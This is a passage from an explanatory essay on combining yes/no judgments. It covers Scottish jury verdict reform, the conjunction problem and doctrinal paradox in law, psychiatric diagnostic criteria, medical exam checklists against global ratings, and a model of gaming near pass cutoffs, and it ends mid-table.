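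Half the juries could choose between two verdicts and half among three. The researchers also varied jury size (12 or 15) and whether the jury needed a simple majority or had to try for unanimity. Every jury that saw a given trial watched the same film, except for the judge's closing directions on these points.

| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Juries returning guilty | 3 | 4 |
| Juries returning not guilty | 24 | 2 |
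| Juries returning not proven | not available | 24 |
| Juries reaching no verdict | 5 | 2 |
| Jurors favouring guilty before discussion | 38% | 28% |
| Jurors favouring guilty after discussion | 31% | 22% |

The study found no effect on the juries' convictions, but it had too few juries to reliably detect anything but a large effect. With 32 juries in each group and about one in ten convicting, one group's conviction rate would have had to be about four in ten for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

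The jurors' private opinions did differ, and the gap before discussion is the more convincing evidence, since those jurors had not yet influenced one another. The difference is surprising because a juror who considers the case proved beyond reasonable doubt should choose guilty, whatever the other options are, and one who doesn't should acquit. The third verdict should therefore have divided only the jurors who favoured acquittal, but it seems also to have attracted some who would otherwise have chosen guilty. Adding it appears to have moved the cutoff between the original two verdicts.

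The result is less certain for each trial separately. After discussion, support for a guilty verdict in the assault trial was 25% when two verdicts were available and 13% when three were. In the rape trial it was 37% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. As Scottish Legal News' *Not proven* points out, fewer votes for guilty don't show that the third verdict protected innocent people, because nobody knows whether the people it acquits are innocent.

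Jurors were also more likely to favour guilty after discussion when a simple majority was enough (32%) than when the jury had to try for unanimity (20%). Most juries began with a majority for acquittal, so this difference may only reflect pressure to join the larger side. But that pressure seems to have been weaker when the larger side favoured guilty. Among juries that had to try for unanimity, 24 of the 25 that began with a majority for acquittal acquitted, while only one of the six that began with a majority for guilty convicted. The other five reached no verdict.

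### The dispute over the mock juries

Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, reports objections from the legal charity JUSTICE Scotland. With three verdicts available, 6% of the mock assault juries and 19% of the mock rape juries convicted, whereas the real conviction rates in 2018–19 were 66% for attempted murder and serious assault and 47% for rape. All the mock rape acquittals were "not proven" verdicts, compared with 40% of acquittals in real rape trials. Lorimer also complains that the study never defined "finely balanced". The evidence may have been balanced around whether guilt was more likely than not, when it should have been balanced around reasonable doubt.

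Other lawyers had similar reservations. John Scott QC, quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Lawyers sound note of caution over political moves to abolish ‘not proven’*, mentions the "rather small numbers" and the hour-long trials, and argues that the study didn't justify significant changes to the safeguards of a fair trial. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* describes later research by Cheryl Thomas at University College London, which has added to doubts about whether mock jurors think like real ones.

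These are good reasons not to use the study to predict conviction rates, and the Scottish Government report warns against doing so. They matter less when comparing jurors who had two verdicts with jurors who had three, since both groups knew the trial was artificial and saw the same ambiguous evidence. It remains uncertain whether the third verdict would have had any effect in an ordinary case with stronger evidence.

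### Two verdicts and a higher majority

The Scottish government decided to abolish the not proven verdict and to require a larger majority for conviction. A Scottish Parliament briefing describes the original bill, which would also have cut juries from 15 people to 12. Eight of the 12 jurors would have had to vote guilty to convict. A parliamentary committee agreed that not proven should go, but found the evidence unclear on whether juries needed to change. In The Courier's *Lord Advocate voices profound concerns about planned changes to jury system*, the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, warned that the eight-vote requirement would make it far more difficult to win convictions in rape cases, where the conviction rate was already a concern.

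The final law keeps 15 jurors and requires ten of them to convict, the same two-thirds share. The Scottish Parliament passed it by 71 votes to 46 in September 2025. The Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) describes the changes as untested. That is accurate as far as the jury study goes, because the study compared simple majorities with unanimity and did not test a two-thirds rule.

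The new rules apply to trials that began on or after 1 January 2026. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that a jury trial begins when the charges are read to the jury. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, defends the change by arguing that not proven had no statutory definition and was widely misunderstood, whereas guilty and not guilty are "unambiguous and clear".

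A not guilty verdict makes clear what happens to the accused, but people can infer less from it than before about what the jury thought. In the mock trials, 50% of jurors with three verdicts initially chose not proven and 23% chose not guilty. Under the new law, both groups would have to choose not guilty. The Law Society of Scotland's *Not proven and back again* describes a survey in which Scottish legal professionals preferred the verdicts "proven" and "not proven". These would also merge the two groups, but their wording would fit the question jurors are supposed to answer, which is whether the prosecution has proved its case.

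The two parts of the reform may work against each other. Suppose 15 jurors voted without discussion, and each had a 60% chance of voting guilty. At least eight would vote guilty 79% of the time, but at least ten would do so only 40% of the time. If abolishing not proven raised each juror's chance to 70%, about as large a change as in the mock trials before discussion, at least ten would vote guilty 72% of the time, close to the original 79%. Real jurors persuade one another, so these figures only illustrate how two large effects could nearly cancel out.

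The reform's effect on real verdicts isn't yet known. The Scottish Government's *Criminal Proceedings in Scotland* gives a baseline of 140 acquittals among the 365 people prosecuted for rape or attempted rape in 2023–24, or 38%. Even a clear change in that figure wouldn't show which part of the reform had caused it, since both parts began on the same day. Studies of real juries might, and the same Act allows more detailed research into their deliberations.

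## How trade-offs disappear when yes/no answers are combined

A verdict usually rests on several smaller judgments. To convict someone of handling a stolen laptop, for example, jurors must be sure both that the laptop was stolen and that the defendant knew it. Reducing the smaller judgments to yes or no before combining them can give a different result from combining the graded judgments.

Suppose a teacher grades two essays from 0 to 1 on argument, evidence and style. Essay A gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45, an average of 0.75. Essay B gets 0.55 on all three. If the teacher records only whether each grade is at least 0.5, B passes on all three qualities and A on only two, so A looks worse despite its higher average.

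### Four rules for the same two essays

| Rule | Essay A | Essay B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the grades | 0.75 | 0.55 | A |
| Count the passes | 2 | 3 | B |
| Require all three passes | Fail | Pass | B |
| Require any one pass | Pass | Pass | Neither |

Each rule determines how much of a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another. With averaging, a tenth of a point gained on argument makes up for a tenth lost on style, wherever the essay is on the scale. With counting, a pass gained on one quality makes up for a pass lost on another, and an improvement that doesn't cross the cutoff has no effect. If essay A's argument and evidence both fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while its style rose from 0.45 to 0.5, it would lose 0.8 points and gain 0.05, but its count would go up from two to three. No strength makes up for a failure if the teacher requires all three passes, while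 a single pass makes up for any number of failures if only one is required.

A teacher who thinks an essay is only as good as its worst quality would prefer B even with the full grades, because B's lowest grade is 0.55 and the other essay's is 0.45. An essay passes on all three qualities exactly when its lowest grade is at least 0.5, so turning each grade into a pass or fail first doesn't change which essays pass under that teacher's rule. A teacher who wants the average still needs the full grades, because nobody can work out the average from passes and fails.

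Some decisions shouldn't allow trade-offs. Averaging may suit an essay, but a doctor's kind manner can't make up for a fatal dose.

People often count passes because it is easier than averaging scores, and how well this works depends on the cutoffs. B gets more passes than A only if the cutoff is above 0.45 and no higher than 0.55. If the teacher asked ten yes/no questions about each quality, with cutoffs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, A would get 22 passes and B 15. Mixing easy and hard items, as exams do, can therefore restore trade-offs. The same is true when developers add up a judge's yes/no marks to train a language model.

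### The conjunction problem

Courts mostly require a plaintiff to prove every element of a claim. Lawyers in the United States usually divide a negligence claim into four elements: the defendant's duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and damages, meaning the plaintiff's loss. In most civil cases the standard of proof is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50%.

Suppose the evidence makes each element of a civil claim 80% likely, and the elements are independent. Two elements are then 64% likely to both be true, three are 51% likely to all be true, and four are 41% likely. With four elements, a jury that checks each one separately finds for the plaintiff, but a jury that asks whether the whole claim is more likely than not finds for the defendant. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. It also affects criminal trials. If proof beyond reasonable doubt meant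 90%, two independent elements proved to that level would make guilt only 81% likely.

Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, argue that the usual examples exaggerate the gap by treating the elements as independent. If a driver did run a red light, it becomes more likely that the driver caused the crash. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A).

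If breach is 80% likely, and causation is 95% likely given a breach, the two together are 76% likely. This narrows the gap but can't close it in general, because a whole claim is never more likely than its least likely element.

Other scholars keep the separate checks and change what counts as proof. Charles Nesson points out that the plaintiff's story may be the likeliest single story even when it is probably false. If breach is 70% likely and causation 60%, and the two are independent, there are four possibilities:

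| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Breach and causation | 42% |
| Breach only | 28% |
| Causation only | 18% |
| Neither | 12% |

Schwartz and Sober reply that the defendant should win if any of the last three is true, and together they come to 58%.

In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein want jurors to decide which side's story makes more sense, based on factors such as its coherence and how much of the evidence it covers. On this approach, a plaintiff whose story is 40% likely could beat a defendant whose story is 20% likely. The other 40% belongs to explanations neither side has offered. If most of those would clear the defendant, ignoring them means ordering people to pay when they probably aren't liable. If jurors do count them, they must again ask whether the claim is more than 50% likely.

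Kevin Clermont would replace multiplication with a rule from fuzzy logic, a theory of statements that can be partly true. Under this rule, a combined claim is as strong as its weakest element, so if two elements are each proved to 80%, the claim is too. This gives the wrong answer when the doubt is about facts. Among 100 claims with two independent elements that are each 80% likely, both elements will be true in about 64, not 80. The rule may be sensible for matters of degree, such as how well "red chair" describes an object that is only somewhat red and only somewhat like a chair.

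The best answer, which Schwartz and Sober develop from an idea of Dale Nance's, is that the plaintiff should have to prove every element, but that doing so should not be enough to win. Checking the elements is a quick way to find claims that must fail, because if any element is less than 50% likely, so is the whole claim. If every element passes, the jury still has to decide whether the whole claim is more likely than not. It can't tell this from the passes alone, because a claim with four independent elements at 80% each gets the same passes as one with four at 95% each, but the first claim is 41% likely and the second 81%.

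Under this rule, plaintiffs would need to prove each of four independent elements to a probability of about 84%, a demanding standard that some scholars find unfair. But the alternative is to make defendants pay on claims that are probably false.

Schwartz and Sober also surveyed American model jury instructions. Only 11 of 47 jurisdictions in civil cases and 15 of 45 in criminal cases clearly reproduced the problem by telling jurors that proof of each element was enough. The count depends partly on how one reads words such as "each" and "all", and it doesn't show how jurors reason. Verdict forms that go through the elements one by one can also bring the problem back.

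### Three court judges and one contract

A similar problem can arise even if nobody has any doubts. Three court judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
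| Court judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Court judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but different majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant loses if the court votes on the first two issues and infers liability from the results, but wins if it votes directly on liability.

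*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each accepts a different two of these conditions, so all three employees oppose the purchase. Yet each condition has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the conditions separately would commit them to buying the device.

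### Why no voting rule fixes this

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. They want the group's judgments to be as rational as each member's. That means the group accepts every proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted (deductive closure). They then add three conditions on the voting rule:

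- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual views.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap views with one another.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can meet all of these requirements, as the three court judges show. Let P be "there was a contract" and Q be "there was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of votes matters, and each statement has two, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which it has also rejected.

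The argument extends to any larger odd number of members if we add them in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither. With an even number, the group can split equally between "P and Q" and its negation, and it would then have to accept both of these statements or neither.

A group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit consider six possibilities. One is to drop universal domain and hope that members' views are similar enough. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) shows that this works if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three court judges can't be lined up this way.

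Dropping anonymity means giving one person the final say, perhaps only when a contradiction arises. Dropping systematicity lets the group vote on some propositions first and derive the rest from them. A court has good reason to do this, because the law makes liability depend on the contract and the breach. This is harder for groups that disagree about which questions come first. The employees, for example, may be more certain that they don't want the pay cut than of any of their reasons.

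A group can also give up completeness by accepting only what a large majority supports. If there are k propositions, not counting negations separately, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions. Each accepted proposition then has fewer than 1/k of the members against it, so at least one member must agree with all of them. For contract, breach and liability, the court would need a majority of more than two thirds. Two votes out of three isn't enough, so the court would reach no view on any of the three.

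List and Pettit dismiss the two remaining options, accepting contradictions or ignoring what follows from the group's own judgments. Neither gives the group a usable basis for action.

Their theorem deliberately leaves out degrees of confidence. When these are included, the contradiction disappears until someone applies a cutoff. Suppose one court judge thinks a contract is 90% likely and a breach 30%, another reverses those figures, and the third puts each at 90%. If they treat the two issues as independent, they put the chance of both at 27%, 27% and 81%. The averages are 70% for a contract, 70% for a breach and 45% for both, which are consistent probabilities. Applying a 50% cutoff to each average again gives yes to a contract, yes to a breach and no to both.

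### Counting symptoms

Psychiatrists combine yes/no answers partly by counting them and partly by requiring that every condition be met. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the 1980 edition, on why the number was five: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much."

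Under DSM-5, published in 2013, a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder requires a traumatic event and symptoms from each of four groups.

| Group of symptoms | Listed | Required | Combinations that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, such as nightmares | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| Avoidance of reminders | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative thoughts and moods | 7 | 2 | 120 |
| Arousal, such as being easily startled | 6 | 2 | 57 |

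Five symptoms can be present or absent in 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and the 31 with at least one symptom qualify. Multiplying the last column gives 636,120 combinations, the number Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013) report in *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The previous edition allowed 79,794, and they argue that the eightfold increase makes the diagnosis more amorphous.

The increase comes mostly from the longer symptom list, which grew from 17 symptoms to 20. Three extra yes/no items multiply the number of possible combinations by eight. About 61% of combinations qualify under either edition, so the rule itself hardly became looser. Many combinations may also be rare in practice, since symptoms tend to occur together.

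A large number of combinations isn't necessarily a fault, either. A student can get at least 12 out of 20 questions right in 263,950 ways, and this isn't a problem if the questions all measure the same ability. The number matters more if the symptoms don't all reflect one condition.

The rules for substituting one symptom for another are harder to defend. Within a group, any symptom can replace any other, but extra symptoms in one group never make up for too few in another. Someone with six symptoms can qualify if they are spread across the groups as required, while someone with 18 of the 20 doesn't if the two missing ones are both forms of avoidance. Two people can receive the diagnosis without sharing any symptoms. The manual has leftover categories for people who just miss a diagnosis, and Aftab thinks clinicians use them so often because the specific criteria are too strict.

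### Dimensions instead of categories

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, came into effect in 2022. It replaced most of the separate types of personality disorder with one diagnosis, which clinicians grade as mild, moderate or severe. They can then add traits such as detachment or disinhibition. ICD-11 still has cutoffs between the grades, and it lets clinicians record a "borderline pattern", which preserves one of the old types.

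The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, goes further and gives each patient a profile of scores instead of a list of disorders. *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* explains that researchers analyse statistically which symptoms and traits occur together, and arrange the results in a hierarchy from broad spectra down to single symptoms. One broad spectrum, internalizing, includes both fear and distress. Each score still adds up symptoms within one dimension, but the clinician decides how to weigh the dimensions against each other.

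According to *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*, HiTOP's dimensions predict impairment, treatment-seeking and suicidality better than traditional diagnoses, as one would expect if the diagnoses discard useful information. However, *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* finds no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves outcomes. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* reports that studies have measured the dimensions in many different ways, partly because they lacked a single comprehensive, validated test.

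Clinicians have practical reasons for keeping categories. A named disorder helps them choose a treatment and can help patients make sense of their suffering, as *Proposition of a transdiagnostic processual approach of emotion dysregulation* acknowledges. In much of the world, funding also depends on diagnostic codes. Busy clinicians also may not use a complex system that takes long to learn. *Dimensional models of personality disorders* describes a survey in which experts largely wanted to replace the existing categories and supported a dimensional approach, but most preferred a system that combined categories with dimensions.

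The DSM's planning committee also defends categories by arguing that clinicians must choose among a limited number of options. But one diagnosis may affect decisions about medication, therapy, sick leave and insurance, and those decisions are unlikely to share one best cutoff. Aftab writes that doctors set the cutoff for high blood pressure to reduce heart disease, but that the DSM's cutoffs don't clearly optimise anything. He wants the manual to include the evidence for each cutoff and explain when a different one would serve a different purpose.

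In January 2026, the association published its plans for the next edition in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*. Diagnoses would have different levels of specificity and severity, and clinicians would separately record symptoms that occur across many disorders, as well as a patient's circumstances, daily functioning and quality of life. The plan keeps the categories but puts more of the graded information next to them. Earlier attempts to do this had little effect. DSM-5 already included measures of symptoms that cut across diagnoses, but in a later section that many readers treated as optional.

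The radio station WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the next edition of the DSM will be online and that the American Psychiatric Association has no strict timeline for it. Aftab wants it to include HiTOP in an appendix. Another critic, in Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026), argues that the plans don't address whether the diagnoses correspond to real illnesses. Severity grades wouldn't solve that problem. If depression is several illnesses, a single severity score would add together symptoms that don't belong on the same scale, as the current symptom count does.

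## Medical checklists and the judgment of experts

A symptom count gives each symptom the same value in every patient. Many medical schools count a student's actions in the same way, although a question's value can depend on what the patient has just said. Researchers have therefore compared these counts with an expert's overall judgment of the same performance.

### How the exam works

Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in the 1970s. They wanted to reduce examiner bias by giving every student the same timed tasks. The patients are often actors trained to present a case the same way each time.

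*Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, the 2025 final exam at a Rwandan medical school. The exam had 15 stations, run as two identical circuits side by side with one examiner per station, so 36 students needed 30 examiners. Students spent 12 minutes at each station, and the examiner had three more minutes to finish marking while they moved to the next. For each student, the examiner filled in a checklist worth 20 marks and then gave a global rating of "failed", "borderline" or "passed". Some exams use only a checklist or only a global rating.

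### Why experienced doctors can lose marks

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) provides the best-known evidence against checklists. In the study, 14 clinical clerks (medical students working with patients), 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with actors. Examiners marked them on a yes/no checklist and a global rating. The practising physicians scored significantly higher than the residents and clerks on the global ratings, but significantly lower than both groups on the checklist.

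The usual explanation is that experts skip steps that a case makes unnecessary. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) describes beginners as collecting a lot of information without much structure, while experts respond to what they notice and go straight to the main problem. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions, but the patient's opening words leave only eight worth asking. A student who asks 16 questions but misses two of the important eight gets 16 marks. An experienced doctor who asks all eight and four others gets only 12, despite having found out everything that mattered.

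Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for this difference in style in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*. They used groups of the same size and interviews of the same length, and coded everything the participants said as a question, an empathic comment, a summary and so on. Questions made up 76% of what clerks said and 67% of what the experienced physicians said. But the groups' patterns over time differed significantly only for summaries, and the researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to be counted. This only weakly supports the explanation. Sorting remarks by type also can't show whether the questions that experts left out were the unnecessary ones.

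Exam technique may be part of the reason too. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on broader ratings. They asked many closed questions to gather facts, while students who expected broader ratings asked more open ones. A practising physician may be out of the habit of asking questions to earn marks. Examiners might also give higher global ratings to someone who looks and sounds like an experienced doctor, regardless of how good the interview is.

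### Surgeons at the bench

Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training on simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating, so the second surgeon's rating couldn't have come from filling in a checklist.

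Checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training. Adding the first surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Global ratings were also more consistent from station to station (0.89 for the surgeon with the checklist and 0.85 for the one without) than checklist scores (0.79). Filling in a checklist first didn't make the global rating significantly better.

A surgeon who could guess a resident's seniority might have rated senior residents more generously. But the global ratings also predicted separate evaluations of the finished operations better than the checklist did, which is harder to explain by that bias. Unlike the checklist in the psychiatric interviews, this one still tracked training fairly well and didn't rank the most experienced people last, though it measured skill less precisely than the global ratings.

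### The evidence in favour of checklists

Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?*, call the superiority of global ratings a "doctrine" based mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three exams taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores didn't at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations. The other 13 fitted neither pattern, but Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive to training as ratings at most stations.

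This is good evidence that checklists can measure progress during training. It doesn't show how doctors with years of independent practice would score, because none took these exams. Both studies' results could be true if checklist scores rise while doctors are learning the full routine and fall once they know which parts to leave out.

Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, reviewed 45 studies with 1,819 trainees, mostly on simulated technical tasks such as surgery and endoscopy. Checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76. This may overstate their agreement, since the same person filled in both forms in 39 of the studies. The review also compared three kinds of reliability, where 1 is perfect:

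| | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Do two raters agree? | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Do candidates perform consistently across stations? | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Do the items on one form agree with each other? | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The first row contradicts both the common belief that checklists make raters agree much more and the criticism that their objectivity is an illusion. The second row favours global ratings, but Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all the exams used the same global scale at every station, while each station had its own checklist. The last row is the least certain, because the checklist figure comes from only four studies. High agreement between items can also come from a bias called the halo effect, in which an examiner who likes a candidate gives high marks for everything.

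Checklists and global ratings usually distinguished levels of training about equally well. When they differed, the global rating typically did better. Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to non-technical tasks, and the psychiatric interviews that started much of the argument were non-technical.

### Recent comparisons among students

In the Rwandan exam, students' average checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.92. Mahmoud found a correlation of 0.86 among 71 final-year students in Saudi Arabia, using ratings of competence, communication, knowledge and empathy. But all of these students were near the end of the same degree, so the high correlations don't show that checklist scores would be fair to an experienced doctor.

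Agreement between checklist scores and global ratings can also vary a great deal within one school. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two at 20 stations taken by 93 students. The variance they shared ranged from 35% at a physical examination station to 87% at a station on managing treatment. The type of task explains only some of this, since history-taking stations ranged from 40% to 85%.

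Ibrahim and colleagues argue that global ratings captured differences that the checklists missed. They report that no student scored below the 64.4% pass mark on any station's checklist, but examiners gave six failing global ratings across four stations. An overall rating can reflect a dangerous mistake by someone who has done most of the listed steps. But 469 of the 540 global ratings were "passed", and at two stations the examiners passed everyone even though the checklist scores varied.

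The lack of checklist failures is also surprising. At one station, the average score was 76% and the standard deviation was 13.6 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the students would have scored below 64.4%.

### Checklists with graded items

A checklist item can have more levels than yes and no. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year exam at Leeds in which some items had three levels. For example, a student who measured blood pressure to within 5% got full credit, and one who was within 10% got partial credit. Simple steps such as washing hands remained yes/no.

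Homer and colleagues rescored the exam for about 260 students. On items graded "not done", "done" or "done well", they gave a point only for "done well". They also weighted all items equally and recalculated the pass mark. The reliability of the scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. But the result, which decided whether a student had to take another 12 stations, changed for eight students (3%). Five of them met the standard only under the simpler scoring, and three only under the original.

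The researchers estimate that the change affected about 30% of borderline students. The estimate assumes that a tenth of the class was borderline and that all eight students were in that tenth. The rescoring also removed the items' different weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making the marks yes/no.

*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* gives another reason to think that the yes/no format causes some of the trouble. In a test of 45 physicians performing ultrasound scans of the heart, both a checklist and a global rating distinguished levels of expertise. The study suggests that the checklist may have done well because each item was scored on a five-point scale instead of yes/no. This is a guess, because the study didn't test a yes/no version of the same list.

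Graded items record how well someone did a step, but an expert who rightly skips the step still gets the lowest mark on a five-point item, for "not done".

### Checklists that remind people what to do

Surgical teams use checklists to remind people to do things before it is too late, not to grade how thorough they are. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and later checks that no needles or sponges are missing.

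Yes/no answers suit many of these steps. If a sponge count is even slightly off, there may be a sponge inside the patient. Some items also allow for context. For example, the team can confirm either that the patient received antibiotics within the past hour or that the operation doesn't call for them.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Ontario's government had begun requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

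| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both declines were statistically significant at the eight hospitals, but neither was in Ontario. The Ontario results are compatible with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the earlier study.

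Neither study had a control group, so something other than the checklist could have affected the results. The eight hospitals did carry out more of the listed steps. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and the share whose identity and operation the team confirmed aloud rose from 54% to 92%. At one hospital, though, staff were already taking all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure didn't change, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, since the checklist also introduced team briefings. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect).

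Urbach and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disappointing results in Ontario. One is that teams may not have used the checklist properly, even though hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports similar doubts from Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients with a completed checklist, but Urbach and colleagues think much of that pattern reflects which patients got one. Teams may have less time to complete the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die.

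Training may also matter. Most Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training, which had accompanied the checklist in several of the successful studies. The earlier results may also have been too optimistic, because of the Hawthorne effect and because hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it.

The patients also differed. About 61% of those in Ontario went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. Many Ontario patients therefore had little risk to reduce. This can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital didn't fall significantly either.

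There is better evidence that checklists get people to carry out essential steps than that requiring checklists saves lives. A tick is a poor record of how carefully a team did the check, since a rushed confirmation and a real conversation both count as "yes".

### Choosing a form for the candidate, the task and the rater

A checklist is fairest to candidates who are still learning a routine and should demonstrate all of it. It is riskier for experienced doctors, who may have good reasons to depart from the routine.

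It also matters whether a step is always required. Every student should wash their hands before examining a patient, but not every patient needs the same 20 questions. Exam boards could borrow a feature of the surgical checklist by giving credit if the student asks about sleep or the patient has already mentioned it. Examiners would then have to judge whether the question was still necessary, so the checklist would depend more on expert judgment.

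Khan and Khan recommend that where checklists and global ratings disagree, the checklist should mainly decide who passes and the global rating should help with borderline cases. Their results don't really support this, because they show only that the two disagree, not which is right. If they disagree because good students skip irrelevant questions, relying on the checklist would make pass/fail decisions worse.

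Regehr and colleagues' case for global ratings applies to ratings by experts. ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86* argues that checklists help inexperienced assessors, but Homer and colleagues worry that making many quick yes/no decisions can overload them. The studies in Ilgen and colleagues' review can't settle this, because fewer than half described their rater training.

Checklists may require more examiners than global ratings, which matters for schools that are short of them. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* that a reliable result would take 5 to 13 raters with checklists, but only 4 with a global rating.

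## How people behave near a cutoff

People adapt to the way others judge them, as medical students do when they expect a checklist. When there is a cutoff, one more mark can matter a great deal to a student just below it and not at all to everyone else. Boundary-gaming is trying to get across a cutoff without making the improvement it was meant to indicate. Students may do this themselves, or a teacher may find the missing mark for them.

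### Who tries to cross

Suppose that passing an exam is worth B to a student, and that raising a score by Δ marks costs kΔ²/2. The square means that each extra mark costs more than the last, perhaps because the easy ways of gaining marks run out. A student who is d marks below the cutoff should cross it if kd²/2 is less than B, or

d < √(2B/k).

If B is 10 and k is 5, the range is 2 marks. Everyone within two marks below the cutoff moves up to exactly the cutoff, and nobody else moves.

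Suppose the student instead receives a reward of s for every mark. The next mark takes kΔ of effort, so the student stops when this equals the reward, at Δ = s/k. Everyone's score rises by the same amount, so the differences between students remain. Under the cutoff, by contrast, a student who would have scored 63 ends up with the same 65 as one who would have scored 65 anyway.

The total gaming a cutoff produces depends on how many students are just below it. Let f be the share of students at each mark in that range. A share f√(2B/k) of all students raise their marks, by half of √(2B/k) on average, so the average rise across the whole group is fB/k. The average rise under the smooth reward is s/k, so the cutoff produces more gaming when fB is greater than s.

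Here is the comparison for 1,000 students, with the same B and k as before:

| Reward | Who moves | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for passing, with 50 students at each mark below the cutoff | 100 students, by 1 mark on average | 100 marks |
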